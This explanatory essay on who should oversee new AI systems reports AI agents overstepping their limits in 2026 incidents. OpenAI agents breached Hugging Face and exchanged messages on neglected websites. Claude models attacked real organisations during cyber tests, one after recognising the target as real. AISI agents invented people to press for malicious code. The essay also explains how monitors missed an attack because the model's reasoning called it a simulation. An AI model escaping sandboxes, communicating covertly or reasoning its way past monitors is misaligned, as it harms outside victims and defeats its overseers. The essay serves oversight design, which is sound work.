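This gives employees a formal way to report the kind of observation that a team made in May, but OpenAI still decides whether to publish, and its record on that is mixed. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes a Reuters investigation that found OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring. OpenAI knew and chose not to disclose it, later explaining that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that outside investigators then identified ten more websites the agents had used to exchange messages. Leaving messages on a neglected website does little harm in itself,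 but the trouble inside OpenAI began the same way.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in a total of six runs. The earliest incidents dated from April.

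The tests used environments built by Irregular, a company that designs security evaluations for AI developers. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore did not have to break out of its test environment to reach the internet. When two companies share a test, each can easily assume that the other has checked the setup. Testing the connection before the first run could have revealed the mistake. A chemical plant's pre-startup review begins by checking that the plant matches its design, in order to catch this kind of error.

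Live monitoring might have caught the problem later. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It had focused its monitoring on its own staff's use of agents and on attacks against its own systems, and most of that work did not cover evaluations run in other companies' environments.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told that everything was a simulation. In September, after a fuller analysis, Anthropic withdrew part of that account. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It had reasonably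 wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but its first explanation was also more flattering than the later one.

The models' own judgement was an unreliable safeguard. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway. An unreleased research model stopped after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic initially found encouraging. But when researchers reran the model from points in the same session, it continued the attack most of the time. Claude Mythos 5 kept going in similar experiments until the researchers gave it unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet.

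Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents, also missed a fourth incident. In August, while collecting records for METR, the company found a group of overlooked test runs that had internet access. The incident occurred in one of these runs, in January, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. ITPro reports that the model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. The model then attacked an outside system and stopped only when it reached its computing limit. A working way for the model to end the task might have prevented the attack, though developers usually think of stop mechanisms as tools for the overseer.

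Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four again suggests that the method works for incidents of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the method would catch incidents that look different, because Anthropic had no known examples of those to test it on.

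### Anthropic's changes of 31 August

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. It also stopped its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training, with a new classifier monitoring for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape. In evaluations, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

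At Anthropic, the task has already ended when a person gets involved, whereas under OpenAI's 30-minute rule the agent may continue while people work out whether the alert is real. A slow response at Anthropic therefore wastes time but does not let the agent do more harm. A false alarm interrupts a legitimate test, but restarting a test usually does much less harm than a breach.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices:

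- Confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.
- Ask the model to try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, before the real test begins.
- Check that each task has a solution.
- State what is in scope, and word the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains useful if the connection is accidentally open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
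- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end any run that goes out of scope.

The third practice would have removed many of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board. But it is difficult to carry out in full, because researchers may not know whether a hard problem has a solution until someone finds one.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, tested its monitors against the old incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a separate set of monitors, which check records afterwards for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Because of the model's written reasoning, they treated the environment as a simulation and flagged no real harm. OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning also relies partly on reading the models' reasoning, and its agents wrote openly about what they were doing. A model would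 be harder to catch this way if it first concluded in its reasoning that its actions were harmless.

Human reviewers made a similar mistake in Anthropic's training. They sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the conditions for dismissing a warning.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case

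AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. AISI was testing seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. No agent escaped from AISI's sandbox, and none needed to, because they already had internet access.

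In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A volunteer maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

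On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving one of the test systems. The staff running the evaluation began examining the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. Unlike OpenAI in June, AISI stopped the runs before investigating in detail.

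It had still taken up to three days to notice. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admitted it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It is now building live monitoring that can block actions, and staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

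### How the incidents came to light

| Incident | When it happened | How the organisation found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | An alert about other activity, then a match with stolen credentials | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | A search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure | Roughly three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Collecting records for METR | About seven months |
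| AISI | 25–28 July | General security monitoring | Up to three days |
| OpenAI's later incident | 20 September | Monitoring of the training run | 15 minutes |

A system built to watch the agents raised the alarm only in the last case. The alert that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face breach was about agents' activity inside OpenAI a week after the breach. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face's investigation.

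Victims cannot be relied on to notice either. Hugging Face detected its own breach, but the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs. Anthropic uncovered those cases with a search that took only a day. It could have run the same search months earlier, and seems not to have done so mainly because it had no reason to suspect the tests.

### The limits of the outside investigation

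Almost everything known about what OpenAI's staff decided comes from OpenAI, but the company invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company gave them more than a thousand complete records of the agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

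But OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the training incidents in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's investigation process and planned reforms were also out of scope. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates, but METR asked about the agents' behaviour, so nobody outside the company has publicly examined why the staff let the run continue or who approved the restart.

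OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, but not the general terms of the arrangement. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings. There were also so many records that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

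One reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, agreed that the restrictions were surprising but noted that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back when their first access wasn't enough. The extra visits made the account of the agents more complete, but it still didn't cover the people supervising the agents.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to records from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. METR could therefore ask them what they knew and why nobody had checked the connection.

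## Who should watch a new system, and should it be the programmers who built it?

At least six kinds of people could watch a new AI system as it starts. They see different things, and some have more to lose than others if the system has to stop.

| Role | What they can see | What they are likely to miss | Interest in carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer who starts the run | The code, the logs and the behaviour of earlier versions | Faults they don't expect, and effects outside their own part of the system | Meeting the deadline, and seeing their work succeed |
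| Independent safety monitor | Alerts, reasoning and actions from many runs | Whether an odd action is normal for this task | Little, unless their manager also owns the deadline |
| Security responder on call | Network traffic, stolen credentials and break-ins | Strange behaviour that breaks no security rule | Closing the alert and restoring service |
| Domain expert who knows the work | Whether the results are right | What the system did to produce them | Relief from a heavy workload |
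| Executive who approves the launch | Summaries, costs and what rivals are doing | Whatever the summaries leave out | Revenue and the company's position |
| Outside evaluator | The records and staff the company makes available | Events outside the agreed scope | None in the launch, though they may want to be invited back |

Gaube and colleagues use the example of a radiologist who reads scans with AI to show why oversight may need several layers. The radiologist, a domain expert, can correct a wrong report before anyone treats the patient, which they call real-time oversight. A developer who studies results from many patients may notice that the system is gradually getting worse and retrain it (systemic oversight). A compliance officer checks that the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties. In the first hours of a new system there are no long-term results to study, so oversight depends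 mostly on people catching errors in real time.

Safety monitors and security responders can overlap, but they look for different things. In early July, OpenAI's responders closed the hole that the agents had used, which is normal security work. A safety monitor would have had more reason to ask why the agents were looking for a hole. The European trading rules separate duties similarly by having both the trader and an independent group watch an algorithm.

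Executives usually have the most power to stop a system but the least direct knowledge of it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions on safeguards. Executives are also the most exposed to competition. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive and president called for common safety standards across the industry, citing the competitive disadvantage of the September pause. OpenAI did pause, so competition doesn't always keep executives from stopping a system. But the company's leaders evidently felt the pressure, which is a good reason to let other people stop a system too.

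Outside evaluators can publish what a company would leave out. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report on the breach quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning, while METR's report did quote it. But evaluators are rarely present when a system starts, and they mostly examine the model and its safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone independently checks the wider organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and whether it follows its own rules.

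### The case for and against programmers

The programmers who built a system have read the logs of its earlier versions, so they can often tell a new problem from an error that appears in every run. One OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board in May, about a month before the security alert. Programmers are also usually the only people who can repair the system. A safety monitor can stop a training run, but somebody then has to work out whether the fault is in the tasks, the reward or the model.

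Builders can also be cautious about their own work. Zinn and Anderson, for example, waited for Fermi when they could have started the first nuclear reactor themselves.

But programmers often have a deadline and too much to watch. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. An employee told TIME that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that "we always try to patch them", but it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI could do.

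Programmers also want their system to work, so they are more inclined to accept an innocent explanation for a strange result. Building models does not teach incident response, which includes preserving records, finding every running copy and warning outsiders. A programmer who quickly fixes a bug and restarts the system may destroy the evidence of what happened.

Both sides are largely right because their arguments apply to different decisions. Programmers' knowledge is most useful for noticing and repairing a fault, while their interest in the result matters most when someone must decide whether to continue. So programmers should watch a new system and be able to stop it, but someone else should approve the restart. OpenAI has promised to define who holds each of these rights.

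OpenAI has also proposed a check on programmers' judgement. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs could continue. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process. After the training team makes its case, another team member independently assesses the risk and writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case. The training team must respond. Senior leaders from research and safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

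Whoever writes the dissenting report has the job of disagreeing, which is easier than volunteering to delay a colleague's work. The report would be more independent if its writer came from outside the team and the team's manager had no say in the writer's promotion. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

### The GPT-2 run that went wrong overnight

An early accident at OpenAI shows what can happen when programmers are the only people able to stop a run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year. In one, the researchers wanted the model to continue a piece of text in a positive tone.

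They first had people, called labellers, compare samples of the model's writing and choose the best. From these choices they trained a second program, the *reward model*, to give any sample a score, *r*. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to earn higher scores. A model trained on the score alone can drift into nonsense that happens to score well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty:

total reward = *r* − β*d*

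Here *d* measures how far the model's writing has moved from the original GPT-2's, and β sets how much this matters. The penalty is called a KL penalty, after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. On its own this would usually have produced gibberish, because reversing the whole formula gives −*r* + β*d*, which rewards the model for moving away from ordinary language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The researchers don't print the faulty formula, but their description fits a penalty that was reversed twice and so ended up correct:

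total reward = −*r* − β*d*

Training therefore pushed GPT-2 towards text that people would rate worst, while keeping it fluent. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

This model could only produce text, so the accident did little harm. But software that checked for crashes or gibberish would have missed it, because the program ran smoothly and the text was fluent. A person who read a few samples would have seen the problem at once.

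The researchers suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's *Andon cord* could have prevented the accident by letting any labeller stop the training. A worker on a Toyota assembly line who sees a defect can pull the cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem in time.

This makes sense because in some of these experiments labellers rated new samples while the model was still learning. They needed no technical knowledge to see that a model meant to write cheerful text was writing pornography. But they could only give it low ratings, and because of the bug, low ratings trained the model to write more of it.

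A cord for labellers to pull would not have caught every fault in these experiments. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences. Labellers still preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for the Reddit posts and 84 percent for the news. The researchers suspected that many labellers were mainly checking whether the summary matched the original, because this was quick. No labeller would have pulled a cord over a fault that came from the labellers' own habits. The researchers were better placed to find it, but acknowledged that they had failed to detect and penalise it during training.

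### Yudkowsky's plan for supervising a self-improving AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), written before modern language models, proposed that an AI able to rewrite its own code should stop when its programmers aren't watching. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worried about a *hard takeoff*, in which such an AI improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses humans before anyone can react.

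Yudkowsky began by criticizing how researchers had started an earlier system, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve some of its own rules. He thought the chance of a hard takeoff had been tiny, but it disturbed him that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered it. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had at least calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

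His own safeguard was an "improvements counter". Suppose the AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. At the end of each working day, the programmers check the system and press a button to approve the changes so far, which resets the count. If they stop approving changes, or the AI suddenly speeds up, the count rises:

| Unapproved improvements | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers receive an early warning |
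| 50,000 | The AI stops improving itself and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The system saves its state and shuts down |

The program checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a lot in an hour. Yudkowsky expected almost none of the alerts to signal a real takeoff, but he still thought it better for any sudden leap to happen with the team present than "unsupervised at 3 a.m."

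Under the plan, the programmers had to check the system regularly and, ideally, answer alerts even on holiday. After a shutdown, they would explain to the AI why it needed to slow down, then let it continue. They also had to teach it what counted as good behaviour and correct their own mistakes openly, so it would learn that programmers could be wrong. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat their statements as evidence about what was right. He thought it had to accept the reasons for supervision, because a sufficiently advanced AI would notice any attempt to restrain it.

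The counter's main strength is that Yudkowsky's AI would eventually stop if nobody was awake to approve it. GPT-2's training continued because everyone who could have stopped it was asleep. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines contain a similar idea to the counter: according to Bu, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Yudkowsky called the counter a makeshift safeguard and listed several weaknesses. It counts improvements without measuring how important they are, so one very large improvement might not trigger it. The AI might become dangerous within the first 50,000 improvements, or mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. The safeguard also depends on the programmers actually examining the system before they press the button.

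He also expected human supervision to become useless eventually. Once an AI could predict everything its programmers would say, it would learn nothing from hearing them say it. From then on, safety would depend on whether they had already given the AI the right goals and the ability to correct its own mistakes.

The plan relied almost entirely on the programmers. If a team was in the middle of a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted it to call one adviser from his institute, who should tell nobody else. He feared that publicity could cause a panic. But secrecy would also have excluded anyone who might have challenged the programmers' judgement.

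By 2008 he no longer thought programmers should get that far without understanding much more. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes realising in late 2002 that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been disastrous if anyone had built it. He criticises his 2001 self for recognising the safety problem but not stopping. He concludes that the only rule that could have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

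He blames his earlier attitude partly on status, since AI researchers gained respect by saying they were ready to write code and lost it by saying they weren't. He also suspects that developers fear a rival finishing first more than they fear making a fatal mistake themselves. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that when someone challenged his plan, he kept "finding new justifications for just the same plan". This is one man's harsh account of himself, so it is weak evidence about programmers in general. But it shows that someone who had thought more about the danger than most could still argue himself into continuing.

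Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that somebody else would build a powerful AI first. The incidents of 2026 partly support him, because developers learned about some dangerous behaviour only by running the agents. This is a reason to experiment carefully, but it doesn't show that the people running the experiments should decide alone when to continue.

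### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs to understand what they are seeing. Gaube and colleagues give three requirements for monitoring: the information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and they have to interpret it correctly. The OpenAI responders of 27 June met the first two but failed the third when they advised that the run could continue. A written description of what counts as unacceptable behaviour, including during a hacking test, would probably have helped them, while better dashboards might not have.

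Access to evidence is a problem when different teams hold different pieces of it, as they did at OpenAI before the breach. Bu reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of agents' actions and a way for employees to request the originals during an investigation. An overseer should also be able to look at the system directly, because the programmers' summaries may repeat mistaken assumptions from their work.

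The overseer needs enough time to read the evidence. A company can assign someone to watch 20 runs at once, or to watch one run while finishing other work, and still claim that it had human oversight. When staff load fuel into a reactor, by contrast, the supervisor has no other duties. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can also undermine oversight if they reward people for accepting the AI's results quickly.

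Whoever has the authority to stop a system needs both permission and a mechanism that works. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room for its research. Each job must have an approved safety case, and Control Room checks whether the job may continue each time the job requests output from a model. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI can now cut off a job within 35 seconds of deciding to stop it. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests.

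OpenAI kept this mechanism out of the code that researchers write for their own jobs, because that code changes often and varies between teams. A researcher's mistake is therefore less likely to disable the stop. But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring program triggers the stop, and cutting off a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done.

Overseers also need to know whose job it is to act. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system, they found that naming two overseers created a risk that each would leave a problem to the other. A company can let many people stop a system, but one named person should be responsible for watching it at any given time.

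Overseers also need protection from reprisal. If someone halts an expensive training run over a false alarm, the cost is obvious, but nobody sees the accident that a justified stop prevents. An employee who expects blame for the delay will hesitate next time. A company can reduce this fear by promising in writing not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and by keeping the launch team's managers out of decisions about the overseer's pay and promotion.

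Overseers also need protection after an accident. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can make them scapegoats for failures that began with the design. OpenAI's guidelines avoid part of this problem by making the senior leader of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and the response to any incident. According to Bu, these duties also count in the leader's performance review. That gives leaders a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also tempt them to play down incidents. Someone else should therefore be able to report incidents too.

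### Internal audit

Somebody also has to check whether the overseers have these things. In many large companies, internal auditors examine whether controls work and report directly to the board, so the managers they examine can't easily hide the findings. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies do the same at three levels.

Auditors would examine the model, for example by checking whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour. They would examine the systems around it, including access controls, monitoring and incident response. They would also cover governance, such as who can approve a release or override a safety decision. At OpenAI in June 2026, an auditor could have asked who was able to stop an evaluation, and then asked to see it done.

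Findings about models go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who tested models once a year could miss two or three releases. Governance changes more slowly and needs fewer audits. Gomez and colleagues also suggest that an in-house head of audit could work with outside specialists, which would give the company more expertise while letting it limit who sees its most sensitive information.

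The proposal has not been tested at an AI company. Auditors with the necessary technical knowledge are scarce, and giving them access to unreleased models creates a security risk. They may also be less independent in a company dominated by its founders, because the board they report to may defer to the founders. An auditor who arrives every few months can't replace somebody who is watching when the system starts.

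### An example roster for the first 72 hours

The following roster is an example, not an established standard. A company is about to switch on an agent that processes invoices. The agent has passed its readiness review, and an executive has approved the start for 9 a.m. on a Tuesday so that the first 72 hours end before the weekend.

| Time | What the agent may do | Who watches | Who may stop it | Who may restart it |
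|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9–11 a.m. | Process made-up invoices while the team practises stopping it | Safety monitor, programmer, accounts clerk | Anyone watching, or the monitoring software | Safety lead |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m.–5 p.m. | Read real invoices and draft payments that nobody sends | Safety monitor, programmer, accounts clerk | Anyone watching, or the monitoring software | Safety lead and accounts manager |
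| Tuesday night | Nothing, because it is switched off | Nobody | Already off | Safety lead and accounts manager, at 9 a.m. |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m.–5 p.m. | Email questions to 10 suppliers and prepare payments for the clerk to approve one by one | Safety monitor, programmer, accounts clerk | Anyone watching, any employee who hears a complaint, or the monitoring software | Safety lead and accounts manager |
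| Wednesday night | Read invoices and write drafts | Safety monitor, with a programmer and security responder on call | Any of these three, or the monitoring software | Nobody before 9 a.m. |
| Thursday, 9 a.m.–5 p.m. | The same work as on Wednesday, with 50 suppliers | Safety monitor, programmer, accounts clerk | Anyone watching, any employee who hears a complaint, or the monitoring software | Safety lead and accounts manager |
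| Thursday night | Read invoices and write drafts | Safety monitor, with a programmer and security responder on call | Any of these three, or the monitoring software | Nobody before 9 a.m. |

The safety monitor is responsible for watching throughout and reports to the safety lead. The clerk knows what a correct invoice looks like, and the programmer can tell whether the logs look as they should. Anyone who stops the agent can explain why afterward. If an alert goes unanswered for five minutes, the software stops the agent.

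After a stop, the programmer investigates and writes down the cause but does not approve the restart. A false alarm during the day may stop the agent for only a few minutes. If the agent did something it had no permission to do, the executive must also approve the restart, and the agent goes back to made-up invoices. Nobody restarts it at night, because a tired programmer who wants to go back to bed may wrongly decide that a fault is harmless.

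At 9 a.m. on Friday, the executive reads a report that the safety monitor has written and the launch team cannot edit, then decides whether to continue. The company keeps the complete logs for its auditors and any outside evaluator.

With eight-hour shifts, this roster needs seven shifts from safety monitors, three from programmers and three from clerks, or 104 hours of work, not counting the people on call. A smaller company could switch the agent off every night to reduce the total to nine shifts, or 72 hours.

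## Can a human overseer notice a fault in time?

In the example roster, a safety monitor watches an invoice agent in eight-hour shifts. If the agent works well, almost nothing will go wrong during a shift, and people are poor at watching for rare events. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that engineers often automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable. But they leave the operators whatever they couldn't automate, which usually includes noticing when the automatic controls fail and taking over. As the controls improve, the operators get less practice at both.

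### Why watching is hard

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

It also requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

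An overseer's attention is also limited. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She cited Norman Mackworth, who studied in the 1940s why British radar operators missed signals. Mackworth's volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened every two or three minutes on average. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

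These results are less bleak than Bainbridge's wording, since the volunteers still caught most of the jumps at the end. But about a dozen jumps every half-hour gave them regular practice, while the overseer of a good AI system might wait weeks for a serious fault.

Some obvious ways to help operators notice faults don't work well. A manager can require operators to keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect faults for them, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

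Bainbridge found that a person asked to check a computer's decisions can't follow each one as it happens, because the computer decides faster and with more information. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how several safeguards came to depend on one person's attention.

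Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that this gave the driver more to do. The change also removed the second person, who could have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

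The operator on the night of the crash had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

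| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
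| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

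Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake hard. In a real emergency, Uber relied on the operator to take over during that second, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

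An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding. The NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber could check whether its operators were watching the road, because every car had a camera facing the driver. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

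The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against *automation complacency*, the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a system seldom fails. The NTSB attributed these three failings to the company's safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

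The operator deliberately broke the rules by streaming a television show, so the crash doesn't prove that a conscientious operator would have failed to notice Herzberg. But the NTSB considered long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. After reviewing research on monitoring automated systems for failures, it concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". Uber should have expected its operators' attention to lapse and planned for it.

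Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Robotaxi companies have since removed the supervisor from some cars, which makes the software's emergency response more important.

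### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent that asks permission before each action stops and waits for an answer, so its user, unlike the test car's overseer, doesn't have to spot a rare event at exactly the right second. But nearly all the requests are harmless, so a user who has approved 50 of them has some reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the effect of this habit. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about what they approved.

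Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the dangerous command. Auto mode, in which software decides what to approve, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The human check added almost nothing to the automatic one. Auto mode blocked 937 commands, and the testers rejected only six that it had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 and still let 110 through.

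Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default for most subscribers. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Data from ordinary use also favor auto mode but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, an AI grader found that 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

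Users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read plans more critically than single requests. Asking fewer questions, each covering more of the work, could therefore make better use of their attention.

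People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

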